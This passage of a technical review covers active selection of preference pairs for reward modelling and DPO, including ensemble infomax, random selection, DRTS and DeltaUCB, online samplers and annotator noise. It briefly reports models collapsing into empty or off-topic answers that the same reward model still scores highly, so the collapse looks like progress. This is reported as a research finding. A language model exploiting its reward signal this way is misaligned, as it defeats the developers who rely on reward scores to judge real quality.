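Two studies of language models found that random selection did as well as the selection rule they tested, or better. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, chose comparisons by the disagreement within an ensemble. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the combined entropy and margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues on recent models. Both attribute the result to pretraining. Gleave and Irving think it makes the members of an ensemble too similar for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty, while Oh and colleagues think it leaves a model with little to learn from a well-chosen pair.

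### An ensemble tested on human labels

Ensembles had already given mixed results before this work on language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games, asking for preferences between the clips of behaviour on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. According to Gleave and Irving, this saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks. It made performance worse in some of the others.

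Gleave and Irving applied the same rule, which later work calls infomax, to summaries. They built an ensemble of reward models from a small, 417-million-parameter version of Gopher, DeepMind's language model. Each member started as a copy of the pretrained model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and they fine-tuned the whole network. To make the members differ more, they trained each one on a random half of the labels, counting each label twice.

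The labels came from people and belonged to the pool of Reddit comparisons that Melo and colleagues later used. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. Infomax picked the comparison with the highest variance. Thompson sampling drew one ensemble member and picked the comparison that member gave the highest reward. Uncertainty sampling picked the comparison with the prediction closest to 50%. Across five seeds, none of the three methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection after 4,096 labels, on either Reddit posts or news articles.

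This null result does not rule out a real saving. A reward model of this size trained on the entire pool matched the annotators' choices on only 62% of test comparisons (95% confidence interval ±3 points). If accuracy had risen from 50% to 62% by the same amount with each doubling of the labels, each doubling would have added about 0.7 points. A rule that halved the labels needed would then beat random selection by less than a point with the same number of labels, a difference that five runs could easily miss.

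The study's second experiment is more informative because it tested the uncertainty estimates directly. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and used it as a simulated annotator, so they knew the true probability of each label. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from this annotator and checked whether the members disagreed most on the comparisons where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members, and the highest was 0.36, with 42 members.

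A correlation of 0.36 gives less than half the benefit of choosing with a perfect score. If both quantities were normally distributed, the comparison chosen from 16 would have an error about 1.8 standard deviations above the average with a perfect score, and about 0.6 above it with a correlation of 0.36.

The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated, so summaries it gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But calibration doesn't help much with selection. If an ensemble predicts 70% for two comparisons whose true probabilities are 50% and 90%, it is right on average but wrong about both. For selection to work well, the ensemble's members also have to disagree more about those two comparisons than about one whose true probability is 70%.

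### Redundant batches or poor uncertainty estimates

Gleave and Irving considered three possible causes for the lack of gain over random selection: poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for using those estimates to select comparisons, or a pool in which all comparisons are about equally informative. The last is unlikely, because Melo and colleagues' later method, BAL-PM, needed a third fewer labels than random selection on the same pool.

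Melo and colleagues attribute the 2022 failure to poor uncertainty estimates and to batches full of near-duplicates. Near-duplicates do seem to have hurt their own BALD baseline, which took the top 320 from a pool of more than 90,000. They explain the 2022 result less well, because that study picked the best of 16 random comparisons, a much weaker filter that gave duplicates of one Reddit post less chance to fill a batch.

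Correcting for redundancy isn't always enough. Shen and colleagues tested BatchBALD, which scores a batch as a whole, and found that training was unstable with it and the other alternatives to D-optimal design, with much higher variance between runs. The weak correlation between disagreement and error seems more likely than redundancy to have caused the 2022 result.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the correlation was weak because all the ensemble's members started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning saves labels by keeping each member close to that model, which also keeps the members close to each other. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that reward models from separate pretraining runs agree with each other substantially less than those from the same run, and that reward models overrate the responses scored highest by another model with the same pretraining.

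The conjecture can't be the whole explanation, though. Melo et al. and Dwaracherla et al. each beat random selection with ensembles whose members shared every feature, because they were built on a single frozen language model. Shared pretraining may make an ensemble's disagreement less informative without making it useless.

Extrapolating from their curves, Gleave and Irving guessed that ensembles of thousands of reward models might be good enough. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) offers a way to get that many with less computation. It describes a network by a small number of coordinates instead of all its weights, and keeps a Gaussian distribution over those coordinates. An extended Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each label. Any number of reward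 models can then be drawn from the distribution and used to compute the expected information gain. The method needed no more labels than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, but the tasks were simulated control problems, where networks don't start from a pretrained language model.

### Random selection in online DPO

Oh and colleagues ran a much larger test, using online DPO and newer models (Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B). They took 10,000 examples each from Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data and UltraFeedback. Before DPO, they gave each model one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The win rates compare the final model with this fine-tuned version.

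The current model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a simulated annotator labeled the selected pairs. The tested rule kept the prompts with the highest response entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin. Random selection drew pairs uniformly from the same candidates. Each run had 625 training steps of 64 pairs and apparently used each pair four times, so it required about 10,000 labels, compared with the 768 at which Muldrew and colleagues stopped.

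Oh and colleagues used annotators that varied widely in quality: DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one with 8 billion parameters; Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. In each setting, the same annotator labelled the training pairs and judged the win rate.

The table shows the selection rule's lead over random selection in percentage points of win rate, based on means over three seeds. R marks a setting where one run with random selection seems to have collapsed, and S marks a setting where one run with the selection rule seems to have collapsed.

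| Prompts | Annotator | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 (R) |
| | DeBERTa | +22.8 (R) | −1.2 | +18.5 (R) |
| | Skywork | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| | GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | −4.6 | −1.3 | −11.3 |
| | Skywork | −20.5 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | −36.8 (S) | −11.2 | −15.2 |
| | Skywork | +7.5 (R) | +18.9 (R, S) | +3.0 (R, S) |

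Active selection also did worse than random selection for Qwen2.5 7B, by 4.3 points with GPT-5-nano as the annotator, 6.5 with GPT-5-mini and 5.7 with the full GPT-5. Oh and colleagues trained this model only on UltraFeedback and only with GPT-5 annotators.

Oh and colleagues call the selection rule's improvements negligible, but random selection had the higher mean in 17 of their 27 comparisons. With GPT-5 annotators, the most capable in the study, random selection did better in all six comparisons, and in four of them the gap was more than three standard errors.

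The selection rule also took about 20 times as long as random selection. On one H200 graphics processor, a cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds with random selection, because the rule requires generating and scoring a larger pool of candidates. The extra three minutes would be worthwhile if they saved hours of annotation, so the main evidence against the rule is its win rates.

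### Rising win rates and collapsing models

Oh and colleagues also measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after DPO. Accuracy could fall even as the win rate rose. On harmlessness prompts with DeBERTa as the annotator, Qwen3 trained on randomly selected pairs beat its earlier version 98% of the time, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. With the selection rule, the win rate was 97% and accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

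Some models stopped giving usable answers during training. When Gemma was trained on Beaver's labels, its average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500 on, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. A reward model trained on safety may score empty responses highly because they contain nothing harmful. A Llama model trained on DeBERTa's labels still wrote sentences, but it answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election. In any study that uses the same reward model to label and to judge responses, a breakdown like this could look like progress.

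The selection rule's best results come from avoiding such breakdowns. On harmlessness prompts with Beaver as the annotator, Gemma lost an average of 9.55 points of benchmark accuracy with random selection and gained 0.06 with the selection rule. With DeBERTa as the annotator, it lost 12.35 points with random selection and 0.39 with the rule. Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, though they write in their abstract that it doesn't do so significantly better than random selection.

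The evidence that the selection rule makes runs less likely to collapse is weak. The average loss of 9.55 points has a standard deviation of 15.9 over three seeds, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points while the other two barely changed. Applying the same calculation to the other settings suggests that six of the 81 runs with random selection collapsed, compared with three of the 81 with the selection rule. If both methods were equally likely to collapse, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time.

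The collapses also account for the rule's largest leads in the table, since all six of its leads above two points come from settings where a run with random selection collapsed. Random selection led in 16 of the 20 settings without any collapse, including those with Qwen2.5, and its average advantage over all 20 was 5.7 points.

With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness prompts, there were no collapses, and the selection rule did slightly better than random selection on the benchmarks. The three models gained 0.7 to 1.2 points with the rule and 0.1 to 0.5 points with random selection. However, their win rates were lower with the rule than with random selection.

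### Whether pretraining leaves anything to select

Oh and colleagues offer two connected explanations for the lack of gain. First, the pairs in online DPO come from the current model, so even a random pair is relevant to its current behavior. Second, a modern pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs, so preference training mainly adjusts its style, and a varied random sample is enough for that.

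Some earlier results fit this. The margin rule's label saving almost disappeared on the largest Pythia model that Liu and colleagues tried, and its lead in the film-review experiment shrank as labels accumulated. If a model needs little steering, any advantage over random selection should be largest early and fade once random selection has also supplied enough labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports results only after all 625 steps, so an early saving could have disappeared by then.

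Other results contradict the general claim. SEA, which selects with an ensemble, beat random online collection on the same Pythia model. Infomax beat random selection on the Gemma model that Asghari and colleagues used, which is larger than any model Oh and colleagues tried. The current model wrote the candidates in both cases, so selection can still beat random when responses are fresh. BAL-PM's saving also didn't shrink with larger frozen models, though those experiments trained only reward models.

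The explanation also doesn't fit the results with the GPT-5 annotators. If almost any pair were informative enough, information-gain selection should do as well as random selection. Instead it did 3 to 19 points worse, which suggests that its pairs were worse than randomly chosen ones.

Yang and colleagues found that once a model has learned something, pairs with large implicit reward margins train it less well than random pairs. Labels that confirm what the model already predicts barely change it. This would explain the lower win rates and perhaps some of the avoided collapses, but not why benchmark accuracy rose more with the rule under GPT-5-mini. The entropy filter may also be biased towards long responses. Oh and colleagues sum the score over the whole response, so a prompt that draws long, predictable answers can outrank one that draws short, varied ones.

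Neither part of the rule estimates epistemic uncertainty, so the study is strong evidence against this popular shortcut but much weaker evidence against choosing pairs by expected information gain. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters. They suggest that selection could help even less in models of 70 billion parameters or more, because of stronger pretraining, but that these models might also behave differently in ways that can't be predicted without testing.

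The dataset may matter as much as the selection method. Lin and colleagues report gains for their own method, but they expect different methods to perform about equally on very noisy datasets.

If Gleave and Irving are right, a more diverse ensemble should improve the uncertainty estimates enough to restore the saving, whereas Oh and colleagues' explanation implies that better estimates should make little difference because a modern model has too little left to learn. The results from SEA and from Asghari and colleagues favour the first view, but both come from teams testing their own methods with simulated annotators. A fairer test would be to run an ensemble rule on the models, prompts and annotators of the 2026 study. Another group could do this, since Oh and colleagues have released their code and checkpoints.

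## Whether information about the reward improves the trained model

Better uncertainty estimates help only if the pairs chosen with them are also good to train on. A preference label can reduce uncertainty about the reward, help find the best response to a prompt, or serve as a training example for the language model, and a pair that suits one of these purposes may be poor for the others.

### One prompt and four responses

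Suppose an ensemble has scored four responses to the same prompt. The uncertainty of each score is how far the true reward could plausibly be from the estimate.

| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | ±0.3 |
| B | 2.8 | ±0.3 |
| C | 0.0 | ±1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | ±1.0 |

The best pair to label depends on what the labels are for. Each information gain below is calculated from two equally credible reward models, one at each end of the pair's range of possible reward gaps.

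| Purpose | Pair | Rule that picks it | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the reward | C and D | Infomax | 73% | 0.41 bits |
| Find the best response | A and B | Double Thompson sampling | 55% | 0.06 bits |
| Train on a clear contrast | A and D | DeltaUCB, and usually DRTS | 98% | 0.02 bits |

The gap between C and D could be anything from −1 to 3, so a label on them gives a lot of information about the reward, though both responses are poor. Only A and B could be the best response, so double Thompson sampling compares those two. A label on A and D gives almost no information because A is nearly certain to win, but the pair gives the language model an example of a large difference in quality.

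*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. For A and D that is 3.3 − (−2.0) = 5.3. DRTS, short for double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a random score from each response's range and takes the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and takes the response with the lowest. In this example it picks A and D 68% of the time. Otherwise B replaces A, C replaces D, or both.

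Uncertainty still affects these rules somewhat. If C's uncertainty were ±2.5, DeltaUCB would compare A with C, because C might then be worse than D. But the rules explore only among responses that might be the best or the worst.

### Thirty models writing the responses

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing pairs of responses to label. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses to each prompt. The annotator, Qwen3 235B, scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labeled preferred. After every 64 prompts, an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter model learned from the labels and guided the next choices.

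The team then trained two new models on each finished dataset, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on example responses. They trained the first with DPO and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The second was an ordinary reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models recognise good responses.

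The table gives gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, so +0.046 is 4.6 points. The quality gap is the difference between the average scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

| Rule | Responses scored per prompt | Quality gap | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
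| Infomax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The UltraFeedback recipe scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMinLCB, like double Thompson sampling, tends to compare two strong responses. MaxMin has the annotator score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always marks the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as preferred over the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without consulting the annotator.

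Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 after DPO and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. After DPO, infomax and double Thompson sampling produced significantly worse language models than random selection, by 0.030 and 0.023, while DRTS and DeltaUCB produced significantly better ones, by 0.081 and 0.074. On RewardBench 2, infomax's lead of 0.019 over random selection is just below the threshold, and DeltaUCB's lead of 0.061 is well above it.

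These thresholds are lenient. When the team repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five seeds, the mean gain after DPO had a standard deviation of 0.006, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0085 for the difference between two single runs. The leads over random selection after DPO are far larger than that, but the repeats averaged +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, both lower than in the main results.

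On RewardBench 2, the repeats averaged +0.277 and +0.282, almost the same as the single result for random selection. The advantage in reward modelling may therefore depend on the ensemble's settings. The team tuned the ensemble separately for DPO and for reward modelling, and the repeats may have used only the DPO settings.

### Ten thousand labels against sixty thousand

DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs, a reduction in pairs of at least a factor of 6 to 12. The wide-gap pairs also raised the performance that training could reach, since random selection never matched it.

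Reward models improved more slowly as pairs were added. Training on about 40,000 selected pairs worked as well as training on the complete dataset collected without active selection, so selection reduced the number of pairs needed by roughly a third.

The count also leaves out the labels used to train Skywork Reward V2, the open reward model that serves as the frozen base of the ensemble. This model already represents responses in a way suited to predicting preferences. Unlike random selection, DRTS and DeltaUCB can use these representations to find good and bad responses from very few new labels. In a field without a good reward model, both rules would probably need more labels to work as well.

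### Why infomax trained a worse model

Infomax mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality varied unpredictably. Its preferred responses averaged 3.67, compared with 4.52 for random selection, and its rejected ones were only slightly worse. Double Thompson sampling had the opposite problem. The responses it paired averaged 4.86 and 4.58, so the language model trained on comparisons between two good responses. Liu and colleagues, who ran their experiments with paid annotators in mind, gave a similar reason for double Thompson sampling's poor result there.

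The language model in this experiment also would not benefit if infomax made the ensemble's reward estimates more accurate. The ensemble learns from every label, but DPO trains the language model only on the chosen pairs and never uses the ensemble's scores. Infomax did beat random selection in the 2026 algorithm of Asghari and colleagues. In that algorithm, the reward model supplies the training signal for the language model, so a more accurate reward model can improve the language model directly.

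This does not explain why infomax brought no significant gain to the separately trained reward model. One possible cause is the narrow range of responses. Another is the version of infomax used. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested a version that measures how much the ensemble's predicted preference probabilities vary. Melikidze and colleagues instead compute each response's uncertainty separately and then combine the two values, which can overstate how much a label would reveal.

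Responses C and D show the problem. Suppose one network in the ensemble scores them at 1 and 0, and another at −1 and −2. The averages and uncertainties match those in the first table, but both networks give C a 73% chance of winning, so the information gain is zero, not 0.41 bits. The version of infomax here would rank this pair first, although the 2024 version would skip it. The team adds a training penalty that keeps each network's scores centred on zero, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

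### Learning from a difference in quality

DRTS and DeltaUCB are based on the hypothesis that a language model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what the model already writes (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*).

In a small experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its responses. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised the average to 81.1, so the model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond either example. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. Training the model to imitate the three-heading responses, instead of using DPO, lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

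Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. A student model trains on the answers of two teachers, moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. If $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the better and worse teachers align with the truth (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), the difference between the teachers points towards the truth with strength $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely align with the student's own. With alignments of 0.3 and 0.1, teachers that are right 60% and 53% of the time can improve a student that is right 80% of the time, provided training stops before the student starts copying their errors.

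On real tasks, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. With its original training set, which used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, it scored 63.0.

They then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, always labelling the larger model's response as the preferred one. Benchmark scores rose with the average quality gap between responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one left the trained model worse than it was before training. The probabilities of both responses fell during that training, and the team suspect that the model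 was unlearning good behaviour. This fits the poor results of double Thompson sampling.

The 0.55 threshold doesn't apply directly to ActiveUltraFeedback, where random pairs had a gap of 0.96 and still trained a much weaker model than DRTS. If an annotator chooses the preferred response in each pair, the average gap is positive even when the two source models are equally good. If the larger model's response is always labeled as preferred, pairs in which the smaller model's response is better have negative gaps, which lower the average.

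These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that pairs with large margins train a DPO model badly. Yang and colleagues measured the implicit margin, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB use the gap that a separate reward model predicts. Every implicit margin is zero when DPO starts, so the language model still has to learn even the widest predicted gap.

### How much the uncertainty estimate adds

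MaxMin and DeltaQwen use no uncertainty estimate, yet they produced language models about as good as those from DRTS and DeltaUCB. The table shows the mean gains for other prompt sets and for two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, which also train directly on preference labels. IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed model, and SimPO uses no reference model and adjusts for response length.

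| Prompts and training method | Random | Infomax | DRTS | DeltaUCB | MaxMin | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (61,000), DPO | +0.046 | +0.016 | +0.127 | +0.120 | +0.111 | +0.137 |
| Skywork (80,000), DPO | +0.033 | +0.012 | +0.101 | +0.095 | +0.108 | +0.149 |
| Both combined (140,000), DPO | +0.041 | +0.015 | +0.088 | +0.105 | +0.125 | +0.145 |
| Tülu 3 (272,000), DPO | +0.052 | +0.020 | +0.107 | +0.114 | +0.138 | +0.124 |
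| UltraFeedback, IPO | +0.123 | −0.264 | +0.158 | +0.126 | +0.151 | +0.098 |
| UltraFeedback, SimPO | +0.166 | +0.013 | +0.181 | +0.175 | +0.148 | +0.145 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB both beat random selection under DPO training on every prompt set, the largest of which had 272,000 prompts. MaxMin did better than both on the three larger sets, so most of the gain seems to come from the quality gap between the two responses in each pair. The ensemble mainly helps by finding wide gaps with fewer annotations. DRTS reached 84% of MaxMin's gap with the annotator scoring two responses per prompt instead of 30.

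This doesn't show that the ensemble's uncertainty matters, since a single reward model could also pick the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. Melikidze and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by 1 or 2 in their tuning but report no run with a multiplier of zero, which would have isolated the uncertainty's effect.

An ablation on the pool of models supports the same conclusion. In a separate run, DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. The selection rule was the same each time, so the size of the gain depended on having both good and bad responses to choose from. In online training, all the candidates come from one model and probably differ much less in quality, so the large gains from DRTS may not carry over there.

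When one response is clearly likely to be better, an annotator's confirmation adds little for DPO. DeltaQwen had the highest mean gain in three of the four DPO comparisons without using any annotator judgements. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. GPT-4o disagreed with the size-based preference on about a fifth of the pairs, yet the model trained on its labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 with the original preferences.

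DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection on RewardBench 2 for all four prompt sets, and also did worse when models were trained with IPO or SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the responses, which always come from the same two models. DeltaQwen's lead with DPO comes largely from AlpacaEval 2, where scores rose much more than on the other benchmarks.

The training method also changes how much selection helps. With SimPO, random pairs gave +0.166, more than DRTS gave with DPO. DRTS led random selection by 0.015 with SimPO, about one standard deviation between seeds, and DeltaUCB led by only 0.003 with IPO. Both came close to their best performance with far fewer pairs than random selection needed, so selection may save labels even where the final results are similar. Infomax with IPO reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to almost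 zero.

Reward-model results on the larger prompt sets are mixed. With the 272,000 Tülu 3 prompts, random selection gained 0.360 on RewardBench 2, ahead of DRTS at 0.348 and infomax at 0.306. DeltaUCB gained 0.383, just beyond the significance threshold. Random pairs cover varied responses, which may matter more for a reward model than wide gaps do.

### Sampling to suit the training objective

A mathematical argument for including wide-gap pairs comes from Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, later presented at ICLR 2025. Suppose the true reward gap for a pair is $u$ and the language model's implicit gap is slightly wrong, by $\delta$. The DPO gradient corrects the error in proportion to

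$$\sigma'(u)\,\delta = p(1-p)\,\delta,$$

where $p = \sigma(u)$ is the probability that the better response wins. At a gap of zero the factor is 0.25, and at a gap of 4 it is 0.018, so DPO corrects errors on lopsided pairs very slowly. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(u)$ cancels the factor. That quantity happens to have a simple form:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(u)} = 2 + e^{u} + e^{-u}.$$

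The constant corresponds to drawing two responses uniformly. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, which favours pairing a good response with a bad one. Mixing the two sampling schemes therefore gives every error the same weight. The Fisher information criterion instead gives less weight to pairs in which one response is much better than the other.

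In practice the true reward is unknown, so the sampler uses the implicit reward. Shi and colleagues prove that after $T$ training steps the largest error is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with this sampler and at most $0.588^T$ with uniform sampling. After five steps, these bounds are about 0.0000002 and 0.07. They also prove that uniform sampling cannot achieve the faster kind of convergence.

This result concerns training steps, not labels, because it assumes the exact gradient, as if every possible pair had unlimited labels. It also assumes that each response has its own parameter, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all responses. Because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sampler picks pairs with the widest reward gap only 27% more often than tied pairs. The paper proves that with noisy gradients the mixed sampler's error falls to the scale of the noise, but it leaves the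 corresponding lower bound for uniform sampling open.

The experiments show a modest gain. After three rounds of training on Safe-RLHF prompts, the practical sampler reached a win rate of 80.7%, compared with 73.3% for DPO on the starting model's responses and 78.3% for ordinary online DPO. Most of the 7.4-point gain over DPO on the starting model's responses came from learning online. On a second set of prompts, the lead over online DPO was 0.9 points, well within the variation between three seeds. A reward model was used both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. Its labels were probabilities, which contain more information than the single choices people make.

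Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) derive nearly the same sampler in *PILAF* by working out which pairs make the DPO gradient point in the direction that most improves the true objective. That objective is the true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Half the time, PILAF draws both responses from the current model. Otherwise it draws one from a version pushed further away from the reference model and one from a version pulled back towards it. They prove that the DPO gradient then agrees with the gradient of the true objective, apart from a second-order error.

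Let $\Sigma$ measure how much a label reveals about each direction in which the model's parameters could change. Under the idealised version of PILAF, the curvature of the true objective at its maximum is $-\Sigma/\beta$, so labels leave the most uncertainty in the directions where errors lower the objective least. The shortfall in the objective shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, for $d$ parameters and $n$ labels, whatever the true reward is. An information-gain score is not tied to the objective in this way, so selecting by it can use labels on details of the reward that barely affect the trained model.

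The guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows very large, and it assumes that the language model can represent the true reward exactly. The team's experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters and 161,000 prompts, so the ratio of parameters to prompts, $d/n$, is about 50,000, and the formula can't predict the result.

From the same analysis, Feng and colleagues recommend pairs of responses that are similar in quality but have very different gradients. This seems to conflict with the success of DRTS, but the two results concern different stages of training. The theory applies to a model already close to the best one, with small errors in the reward left to correct. DRTS was tested on a model with no preference training, and it selected from responses by 30 models of very different strengths.

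In the PILAF experiments, Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with a reward model as the annotator. PILAF matched the final reward of the other methods with around 40% less training in the second round, which they count as an equal saving in labels. In the first round, PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling because the current model and the reference model are identical. The saving over both rounds is therefore about 20% if each uses the same number of labels.

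When the model updated after every batch, PILAF's final reward was only slightly higher than that of ordinary sampling, −4.88 against −4.96. But PILAF stayed closer to the reference model, so it scored better on the combined objective, −6.42 against −7.11. A third method, much like the large-margin rule, compared the best and worst of eight responses according to the implicit reward. Its final reward was lower than that of ordinary sampling, at −5.54, but it stayed closest to the reference model and scored −6.77 on the combined objective. A large implicit margin therefore helped in this experiment only if a developer gives enough weight to staying close to the reference model.

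## What annotator noise does to the gains

In most experiments so far, a reward model or language model supplied the labels. Human annotators often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. This noise makes almost every label less informative. It may also reduce the advantage of selection, depending on which pairs it affects and whether the learner accounts for it.

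### How often people agree

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected the Reddit comparisons that Melo and colleagues and Gleave and Irving later reused. They trained their annotators, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Even so, two annotators agreed on only 72% of comparisons. When the researchers labelled a subset themselves, they agreed with each other 73% of the time, or about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from things one reader missed, though discussion also lets one person persuade another to change their answer.

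Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report similar agreement rates for a much wider range of tasks in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time.

The rate was lower for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which many of the selection studies use. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues had not filtered the crowdworkers by agreement.

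*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports even lower agreement between its authors and annotators, at 44% on one task and 38% on another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that those annotators chose among four responses, so guessing would give 25% agreement instead of 50%.

Two studies suggest that agreement remains low on subjective tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their own judgements after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

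A single label usually matches the majority view more often than two annotators agree with each other, because one dissenting label is enough to make a pair disagree. If two independent labels agree with probability $a$, the share of labels that match the majority is between $a$ and $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. At 72.6% agreement, that share is between 73% and 84%.

### How consistent the simulated annotators are

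The annotators used in experiments range from noisier than most people to far more consistent. Dwaracherla and colleagues built a simulator that is 62% consistent, close to the agreement rate for the Anthropic human data they fitted it to. GPT-4, which Muldrew and colleagues used, is over 90% consistent. Different language models also tend to agree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), they agreed on more than 90% of 300 samples, well above the rate for people.

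| Source of the two labels | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Persuasiveness | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, asked twice | Mixed text tasks | About 60% |
| Google DeepMind simulator, asked twice | Requests for help | About 62% |
| Researcher and crowdworker | Helpfulness and harmlessness | About 63% |
| One person, three days apart | Answers that use a memory of the user | 68% |
| Two people | Reddit summaries | 72% |
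| Two screened people | Instructions | 72.6% |
| GPT-4, asked twice | Mixed text tasks | Over 90% |

Consistency doesn't make an annotator accurate. A language model that always prefers the longer response would score 100% on this measure, and several models with the same bias would also agree with each other.

In the three-day retest, people changed their choice on 32% of the comparisons, with a standard error of about 5 points. The task was unusual, but inconsistency within one person doesn't seem negligible. Dwaracherla and colleagues, however, attribute most of their simulator's randomness to differences between people, because they think one person would be unlikely to give different answers to the same question.

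### Different kinds of noise

Sampling noise is the randomness built into the Bradley-Terry model, so the learner already accounts for it. The noise also provides some information about how far apart two responses' rewards are, because an annotator who always chose the better response would reveal only which reward is higher.

Random flips, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button, are equally likely however large the quality gap between the two responses is. If 30% of labels are flipped, even the most lopsided pair gets the right label only 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cap exactly, because its predictions approach certainty as the gap grows.

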